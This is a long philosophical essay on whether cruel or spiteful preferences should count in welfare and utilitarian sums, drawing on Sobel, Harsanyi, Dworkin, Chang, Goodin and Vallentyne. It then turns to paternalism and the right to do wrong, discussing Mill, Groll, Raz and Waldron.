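Even if Heathwood is right that the terrorist is well off, it doesn't follow that anyone should help him. Heathwood thinks a person's welfare always gives that person a reason, so the terrorist has some reason to carry on. But he thinks other people have reason to bring about what is good overall, which depends on whether people deserve their welfare and perhaps on whether its source is base or pointless. Heathwood can therefore say that the grudge-holder would benefit from humiliating his friend and still deny that this gives the neighbour any reason to drive him. The drawback is that the sorter's welfare might also count for less with her neighbours if they think her pebbles pointless.

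*Repugnant Desires and the Two-Tier Conception of Utility* (1994), a discussion of James Griffin's book *Well-Being*, starts from the same difficulty. If utility consists of pleasure or getting what one wants, then vile pleasures and irrational desires may count as morally relevant contributions to a person's well-being. A two-tier account could count everything a person wants when judging how well his life is going for him, but only some of it when deciding what others should do for him. This avoids having to claim that a contented terrorist is badly off. But because the account accepts that his pleasure benefits him, it needs a separate reason to exclude that pleasure when deciding what others should do for him.

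Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, argues that counting every preference as welfare also goes wrong for decent people. He asks whether you would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to your career. Someone can choose the forest without thinking that it will make her own life go better. If all her preferences count towards her welfare, however, she can't be giving anything up:

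1. A person is better off whenever she gets what she prefers, all things considered.
2. Someone who knowingly gives something up for moral reasons prefers, all things considered, to do so.
3. So giving it up makes her better off.
4. Self-sacrifice means knowingly making one's own life go less well.
5. So nobody can sacrifice herself for moral reasons.

Hedonists can avoid this conclusion, because they can say that she cares about the forest more than about her own pleasure.

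In Sobel's other example, Iago wants all of a cake, and Desdemona wants an even split because that would be fair. If each preference counts equally as welfare, the natural compromise gives Iago three-quarters. If Desdemona accepts this way of deciding what is fair, she will now prefer a quarter for herself. The next compromise will give her an eighth, then a sixteenth, and her share will keep shrinking towards nothing because only she adjusts her preference to what is fair.

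So a desire theorist has to leave some preferences out of welfare. Mark Overvold proposed counting only those that require the person to exist at the time they are satisfied, and that she has because of her own part in the outcome. Sobel objects that the goal of keeping one's promises would pass this test, though people don't usually keep promises for their own good. The desire to read out the letter at the wedding would pass as well. Sobel also thinks some preferences are neither moral nor connected with one's welfare, such as a wish, if he developed one, to maximise the well-being of everyone named David.

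If welfare leaves out much of what people care about, Sobel doubts that it is all we should promote for them. He compares someone who promotes only a person's welfare to a waiter who takes an order for salad, asks what the customer would want if health didn't matter, and brings ice cream. His alternative, the autonomy principle, lets informed people choose which of their concerns others should count on their behalf, but not how much total weight each person gets. The sorter could ask her neighbours to count her pebbles rather than her lunch, even if Scanlon is right that lunch is more urgent. But the principle also allows the grudge-holder to put all of his weight behind the humiliation.

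## Should cruel preferences be counted when interests are added up?

A neighbour can refuse the grudge-holder a lift without adding up anyone's interests. But a council that adds up what everyone would gain or lose has to decide whether to count the enjoyment some people would get from another person's misfortune.

In *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), the book in which Smart defended his deluded sadist, Bernard Williams imagined a small minority that does no particular harm. The other citizens are so prejudiced that they find just knowing the minority is there very disagreeable, and someone proposes removing it. If the minority is small enough and the prejudice strong enough, a utilitarian sum could favour removal. Williams asked whether the prejudiced citizens' discomfort should count at all.

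The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen made a broader attack on welfarism, the view that only people's levels of well-being matter in judging outcomes. Howard Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000) retells Sen's comparison of two ways one person can gain at another's expense. The numbers here are only illustrative.

| | Poorer person | Richer person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 4 | 10 | 14 |
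| The government taxes the richer person to help the poorer | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| The government lets the poorer person torture the richer for pleasure | 7 | 8 | 15 |

A welfarist has to rank the last two rows equally, because each person is exactly as well off in one as in the other. Caring about equality as well as the total doesn't change this, since the two rows are equally unequal. Torture would normally reduce its victim's welfare far more than a tax would, but one can make the tax heavier or the torture briefer until the losses match. Anyone who still thinks the tax is better must be considering where the welfare comes from.

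### How many persecutors would it take?

R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism against cases of cruel preferences in an essay in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He conceded that if a Nazi's desire not to have Jews around were intense enough to outweigh all the suffering that removing them would cause, we ought to satisfy it. But he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that intense. He argued similarly that a sadist's victim normally suffers more than the sadist enjoys, that sadists can often be cured or find other pleasures, and that letting them act on their desires would have enormous side-effects.

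Hare also thought critics were misusing people's moral intuitions. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At one level people rely on fairly simple principles, which they learn through moral education and need when under stress. At the other they work out what is best in a particular case, with plenty of time and full knowledge of the facts. Well-brought-up people will recoil from giving the fantastic Nazi what he wants, but Hare thought their reaction was not evidence about what is right in this case, because the principles behind it were not meant for such cases.

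Chang answers that the case works with many ordinary Nazis and doesn't need an implausibly extreme one. Suppose removing a minority lowers each member's welfare by 1,000 units and spares each prejudiced citizen a discomfort of only 1 unit.

| Members of the minority | Prejudiced citizens | Total loss | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |

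Each citizen's prejudice is no stronger in the second row than in the first, but the sum now favours removal. As with the gloating spectators, there is a threshold, here 1,000 prejudiced citizens for each member of the minority. Hare could also count the fear that other minorities would feel, but that would only raise the threshold. Giving the prejudice less weight has the same effect. If each citizen's discomfort counts at a hundredth of its strength, the 50 people in the minority are safe from 100,000 citizens but not from six million. Chang concludes that the prejudice would have to be given zero weight.

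Hare also replied that it is better to steer institutions away from harmful pleasures and hope that people lose their taste for them. But Chang points out that persecution would then be wrong partly because prejudice can change, and most of us would oppose persecution even if we were sure that the prejudice was permanent. He also notes that Hare shows only that our intuitions might be mistaken about unusual cases. Someone who knows all the facts and thinks carefully about Williams's minority may still believe that the majority's disgust is no reason to remove the minority.

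Prejudice can also affect ordinary decisions. Suppose a town is deciding whether to admit ten refugee families. Each family would gain 50 units, 500 in all, and the ordinary burdens on the town, such as crowded classrooms, come to 480, so the town should admit them. But if 1,000 residents mildly dislike foreigners, and the newcomers would cause each of them 0.05 units of irritation, the burdens rise to 530 and the sum implies that the town should turn the families away. It seems just as wrong to let the irritation decide the outcome here.

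### Spite, kindness and six aunts

A natural remedy is to leave out cruel preferences before adding up the rest. The economist John Harsanyi, himself a utilitarian, proposed this in another essay in the same volume. He wanted to exclude "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

Harsanyi otherwise relied on what he called preference autonomy, the principle that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good or bad for that person. He corrected those wants for false beliefs, careless reasoning and strong passing emotions. But a calm and well-informed man can still bear a grudge, so Harsanyi needed a separate reason to exclude malice. He found it in the sympathy that he thought lay behind all utilitarian commitments. Goodwill towards one person, however strong, can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi wrote that the spiteful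 man remains a member of the moral community, but that the part of his personality that harbours the spite is excluded.

This filter excludes spiteful preferences but keeps kind ones. Harsanyi expected most people to care more about their family and friends than about strangers, and he counted these preferences along with selfish ones.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to remove much more. He distinguished personal preferences, which are about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. A white applicant might want a law school to exclude black applicants because that would improve his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external one. Dworkin thought the only defensible form of utilitarianism would count personal preferences and ignore external ones. It would therefore ignore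 the preference based on contempt but count the selfish one, which other preferences might outweigh. It would also ignore preferences based on disinterested moral disapproval and, more surprisingly, on affection for others.

There is a case for leaving out affection. Suppose two children want the last place on a school trip, which would be worth 10 units of pleasure to either of them. One has six fond aunts, who would each get 1 unit from his going. The other has no relatives. If the aunts' pleasure counts, their nephew wins by 16 to 10. Dworkin objected to such results because they make people's chances depend on how much respect or affection others have for them.

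Dworkin called counting the aunts' preferences a form of double counting, and H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving the aunts out looks more like undercounting them. Hart seems to be right about the arithmetic, since an aunt's pleasure is separate from her nephew's. Dworkin later explained that he meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument. His objection is that the orphan would lose the place because nobody loves him, which is unfair even if the sum is correct. Harsanyi eventually accepted Dworkin's view, and in 1988 he endorsed excluding all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

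Dworkin thought a utilitarian shouldn't even count the preference of an ascetic who wants less for himself on condition that other people get more, because it depends on an external preference. Chang objects that a planner who followed this advice would ignore the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, count only the hours it takes them, and conclude that she had some reason to discourage it. He quotes the economist Michael Hanemann as remarking that no economist estimating the demand for fish before the Second Vatican Council ever proposed leaving out Catholics who ate it from a sense of duty.

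Chang therefore proposes a narrower filter that removes people's preferences about how others fare or live, but keeps preferences about their own lives, even those based on moral or political beliefs. The ascetic's preference for a small dinner counts, and so does a preference for spending time recycling. The aunts' wish for their nephew still doesn't count, because Chang excludes any sympathy that favours some people over others.

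But the boundary between one's own life and other people's is hard to draw. Chang allows that people's moral objections to coming across pornography in public can justify restricting its display, provided that they care about their own experience and not about how others should live. A bigot could say the same about meeting members of a minority in the park. He may not care where they live or what they have, as long as he doesn't have to see them. Chang could reply that this wish comes from contempt, but his test was supposed to count wishes about one's own life whatever beliefs they came from. He seems to need Harsanyi's exclusion of malice as well as his own rule about other people's lives.

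### Where the standard comes from

Utilitarians who count preferences often say that they don't judge what people want. Sen and Williams object that Harsanyi gives up this neutrality when he excludes antisocial preferences. He can't define them as preferences that conflict with other people's, because everyone who applies for the same job has such a preference. He also can't define them as preferences for other people's preferences to go unsatisfied, because that would include many moral attitudes, among them his own objection to envy. Sen and Williams conclude that the reason for the exclusion is simply moral, and that no formal test will capture it.

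Resentment, which is on Harsanyi's list, illustrates the difficulty. A worker whose employer has cheated him may resent it and want the employer to pay. To tell his resentment from the malicious kind, we would have to know whether he had been treated unjustly. In a footnote, Harsanyi described his exclusion as a special case of the German philosopher Leonard Nelson's principle of disregarding illegitimate interests. He regretted that Nelson had offered no clear criterion for identifying such interests.

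Dworkin hoped to find a criterion for excluding cruel preferences in utilitarianism itself. A Nazi prefers that Aryans get more of what they want, and Jews less, just because of who they are. Dworkin argued that utilitarians can't be neutral about this preference, because their own theory gives everybody's preferences equal weight. But Chang points out that the argument would exclude every preference that rests on a rival moral theory, including a Rawlsian's wish for a fairer society. A utilitarian can also count a preference she thinks mistaken without contradicting herself, just as a returning officer can count votes for a party she detests. The result is still awkward, because she would sometimes make people worse off to gratify believers in a theory she thinks false, merely because there are a lot of them.

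The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, calls filtering "laundering", and tries to justify it from people's own preferences as far as he can. Their choices may misrepresent what they want, for example when they lack information. They may agree to stop meddling in each other's lives if everyone else does the same. They may also wish they didn't have a certain preference, as the grudge-holder would if he were ashamed of his grudge. Or the preference may conflict with a commitment they don't admit to. Goodin's example, borrowed from Gerald Dworkin, is a driver who can't be bothered to wear a seat belt although all his plans depend on staying alive and well.

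Goodin thinks sadists have a conflict of this last kind. A sadist finds it more satisfying to kick a man than a dog, but only because society recognises that a man has greater dignity. So the sadist implicitly prefers public policy to respect other people's dignity, even if he demands the opposite. Altruists have no such conflict, so Goodin can leave cruel preferences out of the count while still including kind ones.

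This argument is ingenious, but it is less of a problem for a sadist than Goodin suggests. The grudge-holder does need the wedding guests to think well of his former friend, or the letter will have little effect. But he can consistently want the town to respect the friend except for ten minutes at the reception. An agreement to stop meddling doesn't protect Williams's minority either, since a large majority has little to fear from the meddling of a few people. Goodin acknowledges that majorities will never need anything in return from some persistent minorities. He thinks that if majorities tolerate rules protecting those minorities, it must be because they have absorbed moral principles.

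Goodin also borrows Harsanyi's argument from sympathy. This would cover the grudge-holder and Williams's majority, but it judges preferences by a moral standard. He concedes that we may need to launder preferences more thoroughly than people's own wants can justify.

| Preference | Harsanyi in 1982 | Ronald Dworkin | Goodin | Chang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man wants his former friend humiliated | out | out | out | out |
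| An aunt wants her nephew to get the last place | in | out | in | out |
| An ascetic wants to eat little so that others have more | in, if sympathy moves him | out | in | in |
| Believers want to stop other people from working on the Sabbath | out, if the wish is a moral one | out | out, if they accept mutual tolerance | out |

These filters bring in a moral standard, but that isn't a serious objection to them, because adding up preferences already depends on one. A council that gives every resident's preferences equal weight has decided that the residents matter equally. That judgment doesn't come from the residents' preferences, and many residents may disagree with it.

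Chang uses this point to answer Eric Rakowski, who thinks that a utilitarian who excludes external preferences abandons the idea behind utilitarianism. Chang replies that this depends on what the idea is. One version is to adopt the principles that self-interested people would choose if they didn't know their own desires. They might well want every desire to count, since any of them could turn out to be a bigot. Another is to adopt the principles that an observer who cared equally about everybody would choose, and she could refuse to count a preference that denies other people the same concern. The bigot, or Hart on his behalf, could object that she is ignoring something he cares about, but she still gives full weight to his health, wages and food. Chang accepts that this theory is no longer welfarist, because it takes into account the source of people's welfare as well as the amount.

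The council would still have to find out which preferences are cruel, and residents who oppose a hostel seldom give spite as their reason. Goodin thinks that people filter some of their own preferences when they decide things together. He cites observers of village meetings in Thailand, who found that villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, and that they cared more about the good of the community as the discussion went on. He also suggests that legislatures should forbid racist remarks about citizens in debate, much as they already forbid members to insult each other. He admits that racist bills could still pass and that everyone might know why, so the rule would be little more than a polite fiction. But he thinks it would be worth having, because a government humiliates people when it treats contempt for them as something to weigh.

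### Opera for someone who hates it

In *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, Peter Vallentyne (1991) thinks it is a mistake to ignore cruel or meddlesome preferences completely, since people care about satisfying them. He calls the welfare that comes from suspect attitudes unauthorised, and which attitudes are suspect depends on the moral theory. Subtracting unauthorised welfare from a person's full welfare leaves what he calls reconstructed welfare.

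In his example, Robert can play either disco or opera for Maria. He likes them equally, but she likes only disco. Robert also enjoys making her listen to music she dislikes, so playing opera is worth another 60 units to him.

| | Robert, full | Maria, full | Total, full | Robert, reconstructed | Maria, reconstructed | Total, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
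| Opera | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

If we count everything, the two options tie at 120, so a utilitarian would have to say that Robert may play either. If we leave out his pleasure in Maria's dislike, disco wins by 120 to 60. That seems right, since Maria would otherwise lose her evening's music to his spite.

Robert's spite is easy to subtract here because Vallentyne gives it a separate number. Vallentyne admits that in real people the suspect part may not separate neatly from the rest. Sen and Williams raise a related difficulty for Harsanyi, who measured the strength of people's desires by the risks they would take to satisfy them. The risks a woman takes reflect all her desires together, so if some of them are spiteful, her choices don't directly show what she would risk without the spite.

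Vallentyne then makes Maria a meddler. She still prefers the sound of disco, but she also wants Robert to listen to opera, so much that an evening of opera is now worth 70 units to her overall. If this meddlesome wish is also unauthorised, the reconstructed figures don't change, and disco still has the higher total, 120 to 60. But on the full figures, Robert gets 120 from opera and 60 from disco, while Maria gets 70 from opera and 60 from disco. It would be perverse to insist on disco when both of them would be better off with opera and nobody else is affected.

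Vallentyne concludes that unauthorised welfare may help to decide what to do as long as nobody loses by it. In outline, his procedure is:

1. Find the option or options that would be best if only reconstructed welfare counted.
2. Rule out any other option that would leave someone with less full welfare than every one of those. Vallentyne calls this condition No Worsening.
3. Choose from what is left by full welfare.

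Suppose Robert could also play jazz. Neither he nor Maria likes the sound of it, but Maria badly wants him to listen to it. The full figures are 50 for him and 150 for her, so jazz has the highest full total, 200. But Robert would get 60 from disco, the best option on reconstructed welfare, so No Worsening rules out jazz, and opera is chosen with a total of 190.

No Worsening also protects Williams's minority. If letting its members stay is best on reconstructed welfare, removing them against their will is wrong however many people would enjoy it, because they would be worse off. The majority could still offer them enough money to leave without being worse off. Vallentyne considers the objection that his rule might deny many people large benefits to spare a few a small loss. He replies that the many could almost always compensate the few, and that losing the benefits seems less regrettable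 given that they come from malice or racism.

The procedure does worse with the dentist who has one dose of anaesthetic for two patients in equal pain, while a man in the waiting room hopes to hear the first one scream. The two options are equally good in terms of reconstructed welfare, so both pass the first step. No Worsening rules out neither, since each patient would be no worse off than under at least one of the best options. The man's pleasure then breaks the tie, and the dentist has to let the first patient scream. Vallentyne could avoid this by requiring that nobody be worse off than under *any* of the best options, but then both options would fail and the dentist would have no permissible choice.

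He himself discusses another odd result. If three people care only about how much richer they are than the poorest of them, and this concern is unauthorised, their reconstructed welfare is just the money they get.

| Division | Robert | Maria | Sue | Total money | Total full welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 30 | 130 | 40 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 70 | 150 | 30 |

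When all three divisions are available, A is best by money. Everyone is equally rich under A, so nobody gets any full welfare from it, and No Worsening does not rule out B or C. B is then chosen because it is best by full welfare. If A is unavailable, C is best by money. B would leave Sue with less full welfare than C would, so No Worsening rules out B, and C is chosen. Removing A therefore changes the choice from B to C, even though A would not have been chosen.

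Vallentyne thinks this is acceptable, because a limit on what one person may lose for another's benefit naturally depends on the alternatives. Choosing B over A is harder to accept, because it gives the three people 50 less in total, and the only gain is that two of them can look down on the third. Vallentyne presents his conditions as first approximations, and they work best when the suspect wish is harmless, such as Maria's wish for Robert to hear some opera.

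### Does a thief's gain count?

Economists have had a version of this dispute about crime. In an influential 1968 analysis, Gary Becker measured the net harm of an offence by subtracting the offender's gain from the harm to others. If a stolen bicycle was worth £200 to its owner and is worth £150 to the thief, the theft has a net cost of £50. Spending £100 on policing to prevent that theft isn't worthwhile by Becker's measure, but it is if the thief's gain counts for nothing.

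George Stigler objected in 1970 that society has branded the utility people get from crimes illicit, so the offender's gain is not a gain to society. Chang lists similar suggestions by later economists and lawyers. Robert Cooter thought an analysis of punitive damages might leave out the "illicit benefit" an injurer gets from wrongdoing, and Alvin Klevorick thought an analysis of crime might discount the criminal's gain. In 1987 Steven Shavell suggested that the pleasure of battering someone might not belong in social welfare. But he and Louis Kaplow later argued that policy should depend only on people's well-being. They answered the problem of sadists much as Hare did, by suggesting that others would lose more than the sadist gained.

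Excluding every criminal's gain creates a problem for economists who want to use these sums to decide what the law should be. If a gain counts for nothing because the act is illegal, the sum can't help them decide whether the act should be illegal. When Stigler wrote, most American states still made sex between men a crime. Under his test, what those men gained from it would have counted for nothing, while their neighbours' disgust, which was legal, could have counted in full.

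It seems better to ask what the offender gains. The bicycle thief, like the hungry man who steals a loaf, wants something innocent, so his £150 can stay in the sum, although the owner's claim to the bicycle may decide the matter regardless of the sum. The man who batters someone for pleasure is like the grudge-holder, whose cruelty seemed to stop his wish from counting as a reason. We have no more reason to count his enjoyment than to drive him to his victim's house.

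## When may we stop people from pursuing bad ends?

The neighbour who won't drive the grudge-holder to the wedding could also lock him in his house until the speeches are over. She would need more than a low opinion of what he wants to justify that. Someone can have a right to be left alone even if his end gives other people no reason to help him. Most people would say the pebble-sorter has this right, even if her sorting turned out to be completely worthless.

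### Ends that harm only their holder

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. This harm principle would protect the sorter even if sorting were ruining her back and using up her savings. Her family could argue with her and beg her to stop, but they couldn't take away her trays.

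Taking away the trays for her own good would be paternalism, which means interfering with someone's choices without her consent to benefit her. Mill allowed some cases. He thought a passer-by could seize a man about to step on to an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, since the man doesn't know what he is doing. Hard paternalism overrides the choice of a competent adult who knows what they are doing.

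In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) describes Fatima, who loves loud live music and whose doctors have told her that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. She has ignored their advice, and the grindcore band Napalm Death is playing in town tonight. Suppose a friend hides her keys so that she misses the concert.

Mill thought people usually understand their own circumstances far better than outsiders do, and care far more about their own lives, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. This is a good argument against a council that wants to inspect people's hobbies, but a weaker one against the friend, who knows Fatima well and is probably right about her ears. Anyone who thinks hiding the keys would wrong her even if it did her good needs another explanation.

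### What a person's decision settles

Stephen Darwall sees paternalism as mainly a failure of respect. He argues in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006) that competent adults have the authority to demand, within limits, that others let them make their own choices. The friend might care about Fatima a great deal and be right about what would benefit her, but he would still be ignoring a demand she was entitled to make.

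Daniel Groll adds that people can fail to show this respect even when they do as they are told. Suppose the sorter's sister thinks the pebbles are bad for the sorter, but leaves them alone because losing them would upset the sorter so much that she would end up worse off. The sister is doing what the sorter wants because the sorter wants it. But she has weighed the sorter's will against the loneliness and the bad back, and would have thrown the pebbles out if the sorter had minded a little less. In *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, Groll (2012) calls a will that wins by outweighing other considerations substantively decisive. A will is structurally decisive when it excludes the other considerations about the person's good from the decision, and he thinks respect requires the sister to treat the sorter's will this way.

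The distinction is useful in caring for adults who find decisions difficult. A surrogate may give great weight to such a person's wishes but still makes the decision, whereas a supporter helps her work out what she wants and then treats her decision as final.

Groll's view is a limited form of deference, because Fatima's decision settles only what others may do for her sake. If she had a baby and nobody else was there to hear it cry at night, the friend could still take the baby's interests into account.

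*On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (Sheintul 2022) attributes to Groll the view that hard paternalism always violates a right and is therefore pro tanto wrong. "Pro tanto" suggests that a large enough benefit could justify it. Hardly anyone would blame the friend if hiding the keys for ten minutes somehow saved Fatima's hearing for life. But if her decision excludes her own good from consideration, the loss of her hearing can't outweigh that decision, however bad the loss is. If the loss can outweigh it, her decision was only a very strong reason to be weighed against others. Groll could answer that Fatima's authority is limited, as a judge's is, and that her decisions settle things only within those limits. This view is coherent, but the size of the harm seems to help set the limits, so people who hold it can't ignore her good entirely.

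These accounts are about choices that competent people make for themselves, but people do some things without much choosing. Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, argues that forcibly suppressing competent people's irrational and self-harming acts offends their dignity, even when those acts are not autonomous. If so, it wouldn't matter whether Fatima goes to concerts after careful thought or out of habit.

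### Is the freedom to do something worthless worth anything?

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that autonomy is valuable only in pursuit of the good. He described an autonomous person as part author of her own life. She needs certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. But freely choosing a cruel life doesn't make it any better, and may make it worse. Autonomy therefore gives a government no reason to keep bad or worthless options open. If sorting pebbles is worthless and the sorter has plenty of better things to do, her autonomy gives the council no reason to keep the gravel lot rather than turn it into a playground.

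Raz had two reasons for denying that the council could also ban sorting. First, coercion subjects one person to the will of another and normally expresses disrespect for the person coerced. Second, coercion is indiscriminate. Prison would stop the sorter from sorting, but also from seeing her sister, keeping a job and doing almost everything else that makes her autonomy valuable. Raz therefore defended a version of the harm principle and opposed using the criminal law against victimless immorality. But he allowed governments to encourage good choices and discourage bad ones by gentler means, such as subsidies and taxes.

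The second reason applies because prison takes away worthwhile options too. If a council could make the gravel vanish from the sorter's porch overnight, she would lose one worthless option and keep all the others. Raz would then have only his first reason, which is close to Darwall's complaint about disrespect. Raz and Darwall could still disagree about a tax on gravel. Raz could accept one if sorting really was worthless, but someone who thinks that the sorter's decision settles what others may do for her own good would probably object to a tax meant only to get her to stop.

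### How there can be a right to do wrong

In "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981), Jeremy Waldron described a man who wins a lottery, spends the money on racehorses and champagne, and gives nothing to a deserving charity. Many people would say this is wrong but that he has a right to do it. Wright (2009), in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, lists Waldron's other examples, including a man who is rude in a railway carriage, an athlete who takes part in a racially segregated competition, and someone who works for an organisation with racist leanings.

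"It's wrong, but he has a right to do it" can be true, though it sounds like a contradiction. In the early twentieth century, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld showed that lawyers use the word "right" for several things. A person has a liberty to do something if he has no duty to refrain from it. He has a claim-right if somebody else owes him a duty, which is sometimes only a duty not to do something, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A person can have a liberty, a claim-right, both or neither.

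| Act | Is the agent free of any duty to refrain? | Do others have a duty not to stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The sorter sorts her own pebbles | yes | yes |
| Two customers reach for the last bag of gravel | yes | no |
| The lottery winner gives nothing away | no | yes |
| A murderer attacks his victim | no | no |

The customers have a liberty without a claim-right, since each may take the bag and neither has to let the other take it. The winner, by contrast, has a duty to give some of the money away, but other people have a duty not to take it from him. These duties are consistent because they belong to different people. Herstein (2015), in *A Legal Right to Do Legal Wrong*, likewise defines a right to do wrong as a right against interference with wrongdoing, and argues that the law contains such rights too. Diplomatic immunity seems to be an example, since a diplomat who drives dangerously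 breaks the host country's law, but that country's courts may not try him for it.

Edmundson (2010) describes another common account, on which a moral right combines claims against interference with a moral permission to act. On that definition, the winner has no right to keep all the money, because he isn't morally permitted to keep it all. But this doesn't permit anyone else to take it, and he may still have a claim against their taking it, even if that claim isn't called a right.

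A right to do wrong can't be a general right to do whatever is wrong. Wright explains why such a right would defeat itself:

1. Suppose people have a moral right to do any wrong act.
2. It is wrong to interfere with what someone has a moral right to do.
3. So interfering is one of the wrong acts that people have a right to do.
4. So the right in step 1 protects nobody from interference.

Some wrong acts are protected because they fall under ordinary rights, such as the right to spend one's own money or to say what one thinks. Mautner (1993) traces the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson, who considered a case where a neighbour borrows something and it is destroyed through no fault of theirs. Hutcheson thought that decent lenders consider whether the neighbour is well off before asking for compensation, and don't always insist on their rights.

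### Does freedom need wrong options?

This shows only that there could be a right to do wrong. Waldron also argued that there must be one, because rights protect whole areas of choice that matter to the kind of person someone becomes. If we removed every wrong option and every morally required option from these areas, he argued, only choices with no moral importance would be left, and people need a right to those least. Muñoz gives the example of choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream in *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of a book by Mark Osiel.

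Wright asks why, if the aim is to promote people's autonomy, we should protect whole areas of choice instead of stopping the particular choices that reduce it. For example, joining a racist group and refusing to hear other points of view probably makes someone less autonomous. Wright finds no explicit answer in Waldron and suggests one. People who interfere are biased and make mistakes, so they are as likely to damage someone's autonomy as to promote it. They will do better by following general rules that protect important kinds of choice, even though those rules will sometimes protect a wrong choice. Utilitarians defend rules against lying and killing in much the same way.

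Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the right to do wrong*, disputes the claim that only trivial choices would be left. Permissible acts can differ morally. If the lottery winner had to give away at least a tenth of his money, he could still choose between giving a tenth and giving half, and his choice would reveal a lot about him. People also shape their lives through nonmoral choices, such as whether to become a nurse or a cellist.

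Ori Herstein defends Waldron's conclusion in *Defending the right to do wrong* (2012). He argues that people need some protected choice to do wrong if they are to live autonomously and form their own moral character. He thinks objections can at most show that this reason for the right is weaker, or applies less often, than its defenders suppose. Bolinger opposes both Herstein and David Enoch. The title of Enoch's article, *A right to violate one's duty* (2002), describes the idea more exactly than Waldron's title does, because the person who has the right still has the duty.

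Herstein is surely right that an honest person's character depends partly on her having been able to lie. But people can have the opportunity to do wrong without having a right to do it. A cashier who never steals shows her honesty every day, although the shop would be entitled to stop her if she tried. So the argument from character supports leaving people some opportunity to do wrong, but it doesn't show that they have a right to it. The importance of choice is a better argument for a particular right, such as the right to own money, since a man's winnings would hardly be his own if his neighbours could take them whenever he spent them badly.

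Bolinger explains in another way why people believe in a right to do wrong. We often don't know enough to be sure that someone is acting wrongly, and interfering by mistake can be much worse than failing to interfere. Suppose *p* is the probability that an act is wrong and that we should stop it, *I* is how bad it would be to stop it by mistake, and *R* is how bad it would be to allow it by mistake. Interfering is then the better risk only if:

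*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × *I*, or equivalently *p* > *I* / (*I* + *R*)

If stopping the lottery winner by mistake would be nine times as bad as allowing him to be mean, we would have to be more than 90% sure that he is being mean before we stopped him. He may have debts that nobody knows about, or have given a lot away anonymously. With a suspected murderer, *R* is so large that a much smaller probability would justify grabbing his arm.

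This explains much of our caution, but it still seems wrong to take the winner's money when he has removed all doubt by telling everyone that he has no debts, has never given a penny to anybody and doesn't care. Bolinger could reply that we stay cautious out of habit even when the reason for caution is gone, as Smart said about the disgust people feel at the harmless sadist. A believer in rights can say more simply that taking the money is wrong because it belongs to the winner.

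Wright's other defence depends on what the wrongdoer knows. It applies only to harmless wrongs, and begins with the liberal principle that a restriction on someone's freedom must be justifiable to that person. If we stop someone only because her act is wrong, we can justify this to her only if she knows that it is wrong. But this would give the least protection to people who are honest with themselves. A winner who admits that he ought to give something away could lose his protection, while one who had talked himself into believing that charity corrupts the poor would keep it.

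Callaghan (2022), in *A Revision on Waldron's Autonomy Defense of Moral Rights*, replaces the individual's knowledge with reasonable disagreement. On his view, rights protect actions whose morality people can reasonably disagree about. They don't protect an unquestionably wrong act, and an unquestionably permissible one doesn't normally need a right. The pebble sorter is a problem for the claim about permissible acts. Nobody thinks sorting pebbles is immoral, but people do interfere with harmless things that look odd to them, and she may need a right precisely because so few people care whether she can continue.

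### Where the murderer differs

William Galston replied to Waldron in 1983 that a right to do wrong could cover only wrongs that don't violate anyone else's rights. *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (2021) allows individuals a still narrower claim, against interference with "suberogatory" acts, which are permissible but reflect badly on the person who does them. Refusing to give up a window seat so that a couple can sit together might be an example. But if the lottery winner's meanness is permissible, he is not doing wrong, so his case is not an example of a right to do wrong.

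Galston's limit explains why a murderer has no such right. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) observes that if she has a right that someone not break her nose, she may, other things being equal, defend herself when he tries. A victim of attempted murder may likewise defend herself, and others may help her. If the murderer had a claim that nobody interfere, the victim would not be allowed to resist. The murderer differs from the lottery winner because somebody else has a claim against what he is doing. The charity has no claim to the winner's money, even though it would put the money to better use.

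Hallie Liberto also distinguishes violations of rights from what she calls mere wrongs. In her view, telling an obese child that he is fat, for no good reason, is impermissible but a mere wrong, and others have a reason not to cover the speaker's mouth. Atkins and Nance (2015), in *Defending the Suberogatory*, object that an act can hardly be forbidden if there may be no reason to prevent it. They think it more natural to say that there is always a reason to interfere with a forbidden act, though stronger reasons may override it. Waldron's defenders can accept this. The winner's meanness may give his neighbours some reason to take a little of his money, but his claim to the money outweighs it.

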